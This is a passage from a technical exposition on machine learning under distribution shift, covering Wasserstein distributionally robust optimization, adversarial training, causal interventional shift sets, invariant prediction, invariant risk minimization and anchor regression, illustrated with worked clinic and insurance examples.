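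R = training loss + ρ‖w‖

With weights (3, 4), ‖w‖ is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the training loss, whatever the training data are.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove this along with similar results for other losses. Adding a multiple of the weights' length to the loss is a form of regularization, the standard remedy for overfitting. So for this shift set, robust training is something that many practitioners already did for another reason. (They more often penalize the squared length. That gives the same models, but with a different correspondence between penalty and radius.)

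The formula is exact under these conditions:

- The model is linear in the features.
- The features can take any real value. If they have limits, as pixel brightness does, the formula gives only an upper bound.
- The cost of moving the features is a norm, such as Euclidean distance, and not its square.
- Labels can't change.

The last condition can be relaxed a little by giving label flips a finite transport cost κ. A flip turns a margin of m into −m, which raises the loss by exactly m. With a penalty of ‖w‖ per unit of transport cost, a flip increases the penalized loss only if m exceeds κ‖w‖, meaning that the case is correctly classified and more than κ from the decision boundary. The formula still holds if there are no such cases; otherwise, the robust risk is higher than the formula gives. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prefer a finite κ, since an infinite one amounts to assuming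 that every recorded label is right. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a transport cost of this kind.

In the formula's worst case, the opponent moves a few data points implausibly far. If 0.1% of the data lies on the decision boundary, moving those cases 100 units to the wrong side uses the whole budget of 0.1 and raises the average loss by 0.4993. Moving a tenth of them 1,000 units brings the increase slightly closer to 0.5, a limit the opponent can approach but never reach. If the features are medical measurements in units of their ordinary variation, no patient is 100 units from the others. Limits on the features would exclude such patients, but the simple formula would no longer apply.

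### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. The usual defence, adversarial training, replaces each training input with the version within distance ε of the original that gives the model the highest loss, then updates the model on that version.

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, show that this is DRO with a particular Wasserstein set. Their family of distances averages the p-th power of the distance that each case moves, and then takes the p-th root:

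W_p(Q, P) = ( inf over M of E_M[d(Z′, Z)^p] )^(1/p)

A larger p gives long moves more weight in the distance. In the limit of infinite p, no case may move further than the radius, which is the rule in adversarial training. For finite p, the opponent is at least as strong as in adversarial training with the same radius, because it can leave alone the cases where the model is hard to fool and use the budget to move others further.

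In the logistic example, an opponent who may move every case by 0.1 can lower every margin by 0.5. This raises the loss by 0.28 (from 0.69 to 0.97) for a case on the decision boundary, but by only 0.004 for a case with a margin of 5. An opponent with the same radius but a shared budget (p = 1) can add almost 0.5 to the average loss, whether the cases start on the boundary or at a margin of 5, by moving a tiny share of them very far.

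Sinha and colleagues train neural networks against a shared budget. Their cost is the squared Euclidean distance, with labels fixed, and they set the price λ in advance instead of the radius. Each training step has two parts:

1. The inner maximization starts from a training example and changes its features by gradient ascent, so as to increase the loss minus λ times the cost. Their experiments use 15 ascent steps.
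2. The outer minimization changes the model's parameters by one gradient step, so as to reduce the loss on the altered example.

The inner step could get stuck at a change that isn't the worst one. Sinha and colleagues rule this out for smooth losses, whose slope changes only gradually, when the penalty for changing the data is high enough. The penalty then curves more sharply than the loss, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component whose output has a kink, don't have smooth losses, and finding the worst change for them is NP-hard, so the guarantee requires smoother components. It also covers only small to moderate shifts, because a high penalty corresponds to a small radius. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

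### The certificate

The dual also gives a guarantee for the trained model. For every Q within radius ρ of the true training distribution, with high probability,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + average over the training sample of sup over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ c(z′, z)) + sampling error

The first two terms are easy to compute because the inner maximization has already found the supremum for each example. Suppose that near every example the loss rises by 4 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, and that λ is 2. Moving an example by t then raises the loss by 4t and incurs a penalty of 2t². The net gain, 4t − 2t², is largest at t = 1, where it equals 2. Leaving out the sampling error, the certificate is the training loss plus 2 + 2ρ.

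All the examples moved by 1, so the average squared distance is also 1. At ρ = 1 the certificate's upper bound on the increase is 4, exactly what the opponent achieves. The bound is valid at other radii but looser. At ρ = 0.25 it is 2.5 when the true worst increase is 2, and at ρ = 4 it is 10 when the true worst increase is 8.

On simulated data with two features, Sinha and colleagues found the certificate almost tight near the radius that training had achieved. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they report only that it held as an upper bound on the worst-case test loss. Both plots leave out the sampling error term, which they concede may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest applying the dual directly to a set of test examples, which avoids the term but covers only changes to those examples. The certificate also bounds an average loss, so a model with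 a good certificate can still misclassify a particular altered image.

There is less agreement on whether the shared budget makes a better defence. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, every method classified at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly, and theirs withstood small attacks best but did worse than its rivals against large ones. Staib and Jegelka also used MNIST, and found that the ordinary defence, which limits the change to each image separately and searches for the worst change in several steps, did better than all the shared-budget methods. The attack in their test also limited the change to each image separately, which presumably favoured the ordinary defence. They suggest that their algorithms may not have found the optimum, or that guarding against a stronger opponent may have reduced their models' protection against this attack.

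### What the cost function assumes

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) contrasts worst-case changes to individual data points, which cover only local perturbations, with DRO, which models distribution shifts explicitly. But a Wasserstein set covers a given shift at a reasonable radius only if the cost function assigns that shift a small value.

The choice of norm also affects how much the opponent can add to the loss. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the radius is 0.1. If the radius limits the Euclidean length of the change, the opponent can add 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. If it limits the largest change in any one feature, the opponent can change both features by 0.1 and add 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If it limits the sum of the absolute changes, the opponent does best by changing only the feature with the larger weight, which adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

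For images, the size of a change is usually measured by a norm of the pixel differences. This is a reasonable way to model someone who edits image files and wants to escape notice, but a poor way to model a new scanner. Suppose a new scanner makes every pixel of a 224 by 224 X-ray brighter by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance between the old and new images is √(50,176 × 0.01) = 22.4. Within the same distance, an opponent could turn about 500 pixels from black to white, a patch of about 22 by 22, which might be enough to hide a small shadow on the lung. The label would still be "pneumonia", although the evidence for it would be gone. A radius large enough to include the scanner's change therefore also includes images that no model could classify correctly.

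Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, give an example of a natural change that a pixel norm describes badly. They trained a network to recognize whether people in photographs wear glasses, on data in which the pictures with glasses had lower image quality. The network's error was 2% on new images of the same kind and 65% on images with the relation between glasses and quality reversed. They consider Wasserstein sets suitable for adversarial examples, but for changes in quality, brightness or posture they want a distance that measures only changes in "style", not in the core features that identify the class.

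Nobody can list the style features of a photograph in advance, so their method infers them from groups of images that show the same person with the same label. Whatever differs within such a group is probably style. The method penalizes the model when its predictions vary within a group. Only a small fraction of the images need to be grouped this way.

Another approach changes the transport cost. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) starts from a representation, a set of directions in feature space that the designer believes to be stable across populations. It assigns a high cost to moving a case along these directions and a low cost to moving it in others. Such a cost need not be a metric, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that none of the costs it constructs is one.

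In the logistic example, suppose the designer trusts the first feature completely and lets the opponent change only the second. The penalty for weights (3, 4) then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the penalty for weights (5, 0) is zero. Robust training therefore pushes the model towards the first feature, which is useful if the trust is justified, but if that feature is really a marker of which hospital took the X-ray, training strengthens the model's reliance on that shortcut.

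An infinite cost can also exclude some changes altogether. Sinha and colleagues mention using one for changes outside a small region of the image, which would suit an attacker who can put a sticker on a traffic sign but can't repaint the whole sign.

### Attackers and natural change

The worst case describes an attacker fairly literally, since an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage. The designer needs to know what the attacker can alter and by how much. If the attacker can edit every input up to a fixed limit, the designer should use the set with infinite p. A shared budget makes sense if each edit uses up some of the attacker's limited resources and the attacker chooses how to divide them among inputs. In either case, the guarantee fails if the attacker makes a kind of change that the cost function doesn't cover, such as rotating an image when the function counts pixel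 changes.

Natural shifts have no adversary, so the case for a Wasserstein set depends on whether it contains the actual deployment distribution without including much worse ones. This is plausible when data points change by small amounts in no particular direction, as with measurement noise, which a hospital can estimate by measuring the same patients twice. It is much less plausible for a new camera or hospital, where the change is large and systematic. Experiments would have to show whether training against small synthetic edits also helps with such changes.

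Li and colleagues observe that most guarantees for Wasserstein DRO let the radius shrink to zero as the training sample grows. Such a radius allows for the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from, so it protects against overfitting but not against a lasting shift. Even protecting against overfitting can take a lot of data if the set must contain the true distribution. With n training examples and d variables, where d is more than 2, the necessary radius shrinks like n^(−1/d), so for ten variables halving it takes about a thousand times as many examples. For linear models, a radius that shrinks like 1/√n is enough.

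Their own bound for a given deployment distribution doesn't require the radius to shrink. It has one term for the part of the shift that the set doesn't cover, a second for the penalty for robustness, which grows with the radius, and a remainder that doesn't depend on the radius. Suppose the loss changes by at most 5 per unit of distance and the deployment distribution is 0.3 away. The first term is 1.5 for ordinary training, 1.0 at a radius of 0.1 and zero at a radius of 0.3. Increasing the radius beyond 0.3 only increases the second term.

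These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for robust training doesn't prove that it will do better than ERM in a given deployment. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) derives a guarantee under shift for ERM too, using the fact that a loss with limited slope can't change much when the data move a little.

Li and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the radius can be set to that size. An alternative called robust satisficing can have the better guarantee when the designer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size. The designer chooses an acceptable level of loss instead of a radius, and the method looks for the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training data.

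## Interventional shifts to the mechanisms of a known causal model

A transport cost can keep the distribution of chosen variables fixed. For example, an infinite cost for changing the disease fixes the clinic's disease rate. An interventional set is defined entirely by constraints of this kind. The designer draws a causal graph, decides which mechanisms may change, and includes every distribution those changes can produce, however far it is from the training distribution.

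### Marking the mechanisms that may change

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, called selection nodes, that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between environments. In the clinic's diagram, disease and a selection node E each have an arrow to testing. No arrow runs from E to disease, which means the designer assumes the same disease rate everywhere. Without such assumptions, the set would include shifts to every mechanism in the graph.

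When E points to a variable Xⱼ, the designer may replace that variable's factor in the causal factorization:

Q(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Q(Xⱼ | PAⱼ) × product over i ≠ j of P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ)

The new factor can be any conditional distribution, including one that sets Xⱼ to a constant. In the clinic, this gives Q(disease, test) = P(disease) × Q(test | disease). Each distribution in the set corresponds to a pair of testing rates, a for the sick and b for the healthy, each from 0 to 100%.

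Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, mark the arrows in the causal graph that may shift, instead of the variables, which allows finer distinctions. If age and disease both influence testing, a designer can mark only the arrow from disease, which lets doctors' response to disease change but not their response to age. Marking every arrow into a variable lets its whole mechanism change.

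### Why the worst case favours direct causes

Suppose interventions may change all the features in any way but leave the outcome's mechanism alone. Let g(x) = E[Y | PA = pa] be the predictor that gives the average outcome for patients with the same values of its direct causes. No predictor has a lower robust risk than g under squared error.

Take any distribution Q in the shift set U. Now change it by drawing all features other than the parents at random, independently of the parents and the outcome. The result, Q°, is also in U, because only the features have changed. Under Q° the other features carry no information about Y, so g is the best possible predictor. For any other predictor f,

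R(f, U) ≥ E_Q°[(Y − f(X))²] ≥ E_Q°[(Y − g(X))²] = E_Q[(Y − g(X))²]

The last step holds because g uses only the parents, whose joint distribution with Y is the same under Q and Q°. Since this is true for every Q in U, R(f, U) is at least R(g, U).

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove the result for any invariant set of features, meaning a set S for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in all environments. The parents are the main example. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, puts it the other way round for linear models: the coefficients that minimize the worst-case squared error are the causal ones. The result depends on these conditions:

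- The distribution of Y given S must be the same in deployment as in training. For the parents, this holds if no intervention acts on Y directly or changes its mechanism, and if the noise in Y keeps its distribution and is independent of the parents. An unmeasured common cause of Y and a parent would usually violate the second requirement.
- The shift set must be rich enough to contain the uninformative counterpart Q° of each distribution. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues ensure this by including every distribution that keeps Y given S unchanged, subject to a technical condition on densities.
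- The loss is squared error. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, extend the result to other losses for which the mean is the best prediction, such as the log loss for a binary outcome.
- The variables have finite variance, and the designer knows the true conditional mean. The main theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also assumes that this mean is linear, though they prove a nonlinear version. With limited data, a nonlinear model may have to guess at parent values that never occurred in training.

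Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data alone is not enough to test the first condition, because the condition concerns an environment not yet seen.

A small linear example shows how much an intervention can increase a model's error. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, where X₁ and the two noises are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary regression predicts (X₁ + X₂)/2 and has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the cause, X₁. If an intervention then sets X₂ to 10 for everyone, the regression's error rises to 26.25, while the causal model's error stays at 1. The regression's error grows without limit as the value assigned to X₂ moves further from 0.

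Direct causes can also be the better choice on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a similar model in which the strength of the link from Y to its effect varies randomly between environments. If the strengths average zero, the invariant predictor has a lower average error on new environments than a regression on the pooled training data. With a nonzero average, this holds only if the strengths vary enough.

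### The clinic under unlimited changes in testing

The table compares the clinic's two classifiers under different testing policies. As before, half the patients are sick, A predicts "sick" for tested patients only, and B predicts "healthy" for everyone.

| Testing policy | Sick tested (a) | Healthy tested (b) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 73% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
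| Only the sick | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| No one | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the healthy | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If a and b can change separately and without limit, the last row determines A's robust risk, so B has the better guarantee even though its error is higher under the current policy.

The result changes if testing of the sick and the healthy must shift together. Suppose any new policy adds the same amount to the log odds of a test in both groups, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Adding 2 raises the testing rates to 95% for the sick and 73% for the healthy, and raises A's error to 39%. As the added amount grows, both rates approach 100% and A's error approaches 50%. A's error also approaches 50% as the amount becomes more negative and both rates approach 0%. A therefore never does worse than B, even though the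 size of the change is still unlimited.

The theorem concerns squared error, so it applies to models that give probabilities. Under the present policy, the best model predicts a 73% probability of disease for tested patients and 27% for the rest, with a mean squared error of 0.197. That error would rise to 0.303 if doctors tested everyone and to 0.533 if they tested only the healthy. Disease has no parents in the graph, so the model to choose under the theorem always predicts 50%, and its error is 0.25 under every policy.

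Universal testing is enough to produce this recommendation, even without the absurd policy of testing only the healthy. When every patient has a test, test status distinguishes nobody, and no model can achieve a risk below 0.25. The constant prediction is therefore optimal for any shift set that includes universal testing and keeps the disease rate at 50%. Removing absurd policies from the set wouldn't make test status a useful feature. This happens because robust risk depends only on the worst environment, which here can be one where the features are useless.

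### Keeping the effects that don't shift

A feature can be safe without being a direct cause. Suppose the clinic also records fever, which 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy have, and which testing doesn't influence. A classifier that predicts "sick" only for patients with a fever is wrong about 30% of patients under every testing policy. A model restricted to direct causes would exclude fever because it is an effect of the disease, even though no shift in the set can change how fever relates to the disease.

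The stable blanket includes such features. It consists of the outcome's parents, the outcome's direct effects that are neither shifted nor downstream of a shifted direct effect, and the other parents of those effects. The other parents help to interpret the effects. For example, if older patients run fewer fevers, a normal temperature is weaker evidence of health in an old patient than in a young one.

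Kühne and colleagues show that the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest loss in every environment among all predictors that ignore the shifted effects and anything downstream of them. This is because the other permitted features do not improve a prediction that already uses the blanket. The stable-blanket predictor is therefore never worse than the predictor based on the parents in any environment.

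It is harder to tell whether a model that uses the shifted effects could have a lower robust risk. The argument for the parents also applies here if, for every distribution in the set, the set contains one with the same distribution of the blanket in which the excluded features give no further information about the outcome. Another sufficient condition is that interventions can turn all the shifted effects into independent noise and no unshifted effect of the outcome is downstream of a shifted one.

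Without such conditions, the stable blanket can exclude variables that would lower the worst-case error. In an example adapted from Kühne and colleagues, a hospital has two scanners. One is always right and the other is wrong 10% of the time. Doctors choose the scanner partly according to whether the patient is sick, and how they choose may shift in any way. The scan result is downstream of the choice of scanner, so the stable blanket excludes both and leaves a constant prediction of 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. But a model that predicts a 90% probability of disease after a positive scan and 10% after a negative one has an error of at most 0.09. The probability of disease given the scan result and the scanner changes with the doctors' habits, but not enough to make the scan useless.

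So invariance and low robust risk are different goals. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) likewise finds that using all the stable information isn't always optimal. It proposes estimating the worst-case risk of each stable subset and choosing the subset with the lowest.

### Removing an unstable arrow more precisely

Removing an unstable relationship by choosing features can also discard stable information. Suppose the clinic's test is positive for 80% of the sick patients who take it and 10% of the healthy ones. These rates are stable, but only tested patients have a result, so any model that uses the result also learns something from the doctor's decision to order the test. Subbaswamy and colleagues present a hierarchy of methods for separating the stable information in the result from the influence of that decision.

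Conditional distributions are at the bottom. They use some features and ignore others. P(Y | Z) is stable if Y's mechanism is stable and no open path between Z and Y contains an unstable arrow. A path is open if it can carry a statistical association, given the features in Z. In the clinic, the model must ignore both the order and the result, so it gives every patient a 50% probability of disease.

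Interventional distributions form the next level. They treat the decision to test as if someone had imposed it from outside, which removes all arrows into testing:

P(sick | result, do(test)) ∝ P(sick) × P(result | test, sick)

Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by the unstable factor, P(test | sick). Without that factor, the probability of disease after a positive result is 89% instead of 96%. For an untested patient, the model's probability returns to 50% instead of 27%. If doctors start testing everyone, 89% will be exactly the right probability after a positive result.

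The top level uses counterfactuals, which can remove a single arrow. For example, testing and disease may also share an unrecorded cause, and this second link may be stable. An intervention on testing would remove both links. A counterfactual model removes only the link from disease to testing, by using as a feature whether the patient would have had a test if healthy.

Each step up the hierarchy keeps more information but requires stronger assumptions. A designer can always estimate a conditional distribution from training data, but unmeasured common causes can make an interventional distribution impossible to estimate. Counterfactuals usually also require assumptions about the exact form of the mechanisms, and even an experiment can't check some of these assumptions.

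Subbaswamy and colleagues also prove that interventional distributions aren't generally worst-case optimal. When one variable's mechanism shifts and the loss is bounded, the optimal model is the one that ordinary training would produce in the least predictable environment in the set. An interventional distribution instead corresponds to an environment where the shifted variable takes each of its values equally often, regardless of its parents. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which an interventional predictor has a squared error of 1/4 in training and 3/4 in the worst environment, while a constant prediction has an error of 2/3 in every environment. In this case, choosing the stable predictor with the lowest training error would lead to a higher worst-case error than choosing the constant.

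The practical difference may be small, though. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained sepsis models on 278,947 emergency department encounters, then reweighted the data to simulate hospitals with other policies for ordering lactate tests. The counterfactual model had the lowest worst-case squared error, but the interventional model's was only slightly higher, and the interventional model improved when sepsis patients became more likely to get a test. The researchers conclude that the interventional model might be preferable on average. The counterfactual model did worse than the interventional one throughout when measured by log loss, which they hadn't trained it to minimize.

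### When people choose the shift

Some shifts happen because people respond to the model. Kühne and colleagues imagine an insurer who sets car premiums by the predicted probability of a claim. The model uses the number of safety features, which affects the risk, and the colour of the car, which is only correlated with it. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted and the true risk, while choosing another colour lowers only the prediction. If the insurer uses only the causes of claims, customers can't get a cheaper policy by changing colour, and they have a reason to make their cars safer.

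Kühne and colleagues call this a prediction-intervention game. The insurer, as leader, commits to a model f. The customer, as follower, sees f and chooses the intervention that best serves their own objective. The insurer then bears the loss of f in the resulting environment. The selection node marks which features the follower can change. It must have no arrow to the outcome, but the follower may still change the outcome through its causes, for example through safety features.

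Two related research areas are strategic classification and performative prediction. Strategic classification deals with people who spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision. Its causal versions also track whether the outcome changes, but they require the designer to know how much money or effort the changes take, or to watch how people react to several models. Performative prediction covers any case in which deploying a model changes the data. Much of that work studies repeated retraining, which can settle on a model that is best for the data it produces, even though another model would have produced better data. Kühne and colleagues derive their guarantees from the causal graph, so the guarantees are available before the first deployment.

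Real customers want low premiums and don't care about the insurer's loss, so the robust risk is only an upper bound on that loss, and it can be a loose one. In one of the paper's examples, a model that relies on a shiftable feature has a robust risk of 4/3, compared with 1 for the stable blanket. But followers who want low predictions would choose an environment where the first model's loss is 2/3. A designer who minimized the robust risk would therefore reject the model that does better in the game.

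Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents for two kinds of follower. One is a true adversary, who maximizes the leader's loss. The other maximizes the increase or decrease in the average prediction, minus a cost that doesn't depend on the model. This second kind fits the insurance customers, as well as loan applicants who pay to be added to a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account lifts 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit category, while their repayment behaviour stays the same. FICO, a developer of credit scores, announced in 2007 that it would ignore these accounts, but after warnings that this might breach lending rules, it only reduced their weight. Ignoring them would also have made the scores less accurate for people with few accounts of their own.

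When followers have other objectives, the leader can do better by predicting from the parents than from the stable blanket. Suppose followers can choose between two environments, and one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in the second but is useless in the first. The stable blanket includes this feature and has a squared error of 1/4 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The parents have errors of 1/4 and 2/9. The blanket is at least as good in both environments, but followers who want a low average squared prediction choose the first environment when the leader uses the blanket and the second when the leader uses the parents. The leader's loss is therefore 1/4 with the blanket and 2/9 with the parents, because the blanket leads followers to choose the environment where it has no advantage.

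### Whether robustness requires a causal model

All these methods start from a causal model. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent needs one to perform well under a large enough set of interventions. They measure how well it performs by regret, the gap between an agent's expected performance and the best possible in the same environment.

A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant. Suppose an agent learns which intervention has occurred and adjusts its decisions without retraining. If its decisions are optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, someone who knows only those decisions and the objective can reconstruct the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that influence the objective. If the agent's regret is small but not zero,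 the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose that 60% of a clinic's patients are sick and that an agent must make one guess for all of them, without seeing any features. An intervention cures each sick patient with probability q. The best guess is "sick" while 0.6 × (1 − q) is above 0.5, so it changes at q = 1/6. An observer who sees the guess change there can work out the 60%. If doctors start testing everyone, the guess still changes at 1/6, because testing doesn't cause the disease. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole model.

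The theorem holds for almost all decision problems that meet two conditions: the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, and the best decision depends on the environment. The first condition allows prediction tasks but excludes, for example, a robot that moves objects around, though Richens and Everitt expect they could relax it. The agent must also cope with interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it can't observe, which is a demanding requirement.

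Low regret is a much stronger requirement than a good robust risk. Classifier B has the best possible robust risk when testing can change without limit, but it contains no information about testing. Its regret under the present policy is 23 percentage points, since A is wrong about only 27% of patients. The theorem applies to agents that do nearly as well as possible in each environment, so it doesn't imply that every model with a worst-case guarantee has learned a causal model. It shows that such an agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores the model in any recognizable form.

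To adapt to changes in both features and outcomes, an agent must in effect know which variables cause which. Training data from one joint distribution generally can't determine this, so that knowledge has to come from additional data or assumptions.

### Shifts that the graph describes badly

A selection node indicates that testing may change but does not limit how much. Subbaswamy and colleagues defend allowing unlimited changes in safety-critical uses, where failures are serious and accurate limits are hard to specify. Allowing them can reduce a model to a constant prediction, as in the clinic example, and this is the main reason for later work on bounded interventions.

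Richens and Everitt name selection bias as a shift that isn't naturally an intervention. Suppose a hospital's records include only patients who are sick or have been tested. The sick then make up 79% of the records, though they are 50% of all patients, and every healthy patient on record has been tested. The disease rate among all patients and the doctors' testing practices haven't changed. The designer would have to alter both the disease rate and the testing rates to reproduce these records by replacing mechanisms, so a set that allows only testing to change would exclude this shift.

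A shift can also change the set of variables. When a new treatment becomes available, there is no old mechanism to replace, so the designer has to redraw the causal graph. If the treatment affects the outcome, the relationship the model relied on may no longer hold.

When a cause is unmeasured, the distribution of a target given its observed parents can change even if the target's mechanism doesn't, and the argument for predicting from the parents then fails. For example, let H be a hidden variable with variance 1, let X = H + N, where N is independent noise, and let Y = X + H. If N has variance 1, a regression of Y on X has a slope of 1.5. If an intervention raises the variance of N to 9, the slope falls to 1.1. The causal slope of 1 has the same squared error in both environments, which is consistent with an analysis in *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), but a method that looks for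 an invariant conditional distribution won't find that slope.

The same analysis finds that interventions on the outcome itself cause even more trouble. If a virus mutates or a hospital redefines sepsis, the average outcome given its parents is out of date. In the clinic, the outcome's mechanism is the disease rate. If that rate and testing can both change freely, the set again contains every possible distribution, and robust risk can't distinguish A from B.

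All of this also requires the right graph. A missing or reversed arrow can make a supposedly stable predictor unstable, and experts can rarely draw a large graph with confidence. Even for a light tunnel, a laboratory device for testing causal methods, the graph that Kühne and colleagues took from partial documentation was inconsistent with the sensor readings, probably because of a hidden influence such as background light. The stable blanket from that graph left out two useful sensors that were included by a method that used no graph and compared data from three environments.

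## Estimating the set of interventions from several environments

Data from several environments can partly replace a causal graph when nobody can draw a reliable one. An environment is a data source with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year. A relationship that holds in every environment, although much else differs, may well hold in the next one too. The differences between environments also show which shifts have already happened, and a designer can enlarge those shifts to build the shift set.

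### Testing subsets of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) made a statistical test out of this idea in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*. They assume that the outcome's mechanism is the same in every environment, so a regression on the outcome's direct causes should leave the same kind of error everywhere. For a linear model, a simple version of the test goes like this:

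1. Take a subset S of the features (the empty set counts too) and regress the outcome on S, using the pooled data.
2. For each environment, compare the residuals, meaning the outcomes minus the predictions, with the residuals from all other environments. A t-test compares their means and an F-test their variances.
3. Reject S if any of these tests finds a difference at the chosen error rate, say 5%, after correcting for the number of tests.
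4. Repeat this for every subset, and return the features that all the surviving subsets have in common.

If the assumptions hold, the set of true causes passes the test with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, every returned feature is a cause, because the method returns only features that belong to every subset that passes. This guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets tested. The computation grows with that number, however, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

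In the linear model from the previous section, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose a second environment raises X₁ by 1 and adds 1 to X₂ directly. With enough data, the test rejects the empty set because the mean of Y has changed. It also rejects {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} because the relation between X₂ and Y has changed. {X₁} is the only set it does not reject, so the method correctly returns X₁.

If the second environment changes only X₂, however, the distribution of Y is the same in both environments and the empty set also survives. The two surviving subsets share no variables, so the method returns no features. This is sensible for identifying variables that are certainly causes, but a poor basis for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead use the surviving subset with the lowest validation error, which here is {X₁}.

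### Learning an invariant representation

Subsets of features are of little use for images, where no single pixel is a cause of anything. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues look for a representation Φ, a function that computes new features from the raw ones. They want the same final classifier w to be the best one on top of Φ in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w minimizes Rₑ(·∘Φ) for every e

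Here Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. This is hard to solve directly, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimize Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(wΦ) in w, at w = 1)² } over Φ

The slope is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 wouldn't reduce the loss. A large λ forces this to hold in each environment separately.

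Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model had to tell small digits from large ones. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. A model trained in the ordinary way classified about 17% of the test images correctly, while one trained with invariant risk minimization classified about 67% correctly.

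That test had one unstable feature and two environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with any number of unstable features, whose means differ between environments. If there are no more environments than unstable features, a linear representation that uses the unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training loss than the truly invariant solution.

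For example, suppose a disease raises two blood markers by 1 each, and a second hospital's equipment adds 1 to the first marker and 2 to the second. Twice the first marker minus the second then predicts the disease and has the same distribution in both hospitals. In a third hospital whose equipment adds 1 to only the first marker, this combination would be 2 higher, and a prediction rule based on it would fail.

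With nonlinear representations, more environments don't necessarily help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs resembling the training data and all the features for other inputs. It almost satisfies the constraint, because the training data contain hardly any of those other inputs. But in environments far from the training ones, where the designer wanted protection, a model using this representation behaves like one trained in the ordinary way.

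### Anchor regression

Full invariance also gives protection against unlimited shifts, which the clinic in the earlier examples had good reason not to want. Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), has a dial for the size of the shifts. An anchor A is a variable that influences the system from outside, such as the hospital a patient comes from. It may affect the features, the outcome and hidden variables. (Instrumental variables, a standard tool for estimating causal effects, may affect the outcome only through the features.)

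Let r = Y − β·X be the residual of a linear model with weights β, and let all variables have mean zero in the pooled data. With environments as anchors, the part of r that the anchor explains is r̄, the mean residual in the patient's environment. The loss weights this part separately:

L(β) = E[(r − r̄)²] + γ · E[r̄²]

At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalizes a model that predicts too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

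This loss is the robust risk for a particular shift set, and the proof is short. Each variable in the model is a weighted sum of its causes, plus noise ε, plus a push s from the anchor. Solving these equations expresses every variable, and so also the residual, in terms of pushes and noise:

r = u·s + u·ε

The vector u depends on the weights β. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the anchor, so u·s is the part of the residual that the anchor explains, and

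E[r²] = E[(u·s)²] + E[(u·ε)²]

Deployment replaces s by a new push δ, also independent of the noise. The shift set contains every δ whose mean square, in any direction v, is at most γ times what it was in training:

E[(v·δ)²] ≤ γ · E[(v·s)²] for every v

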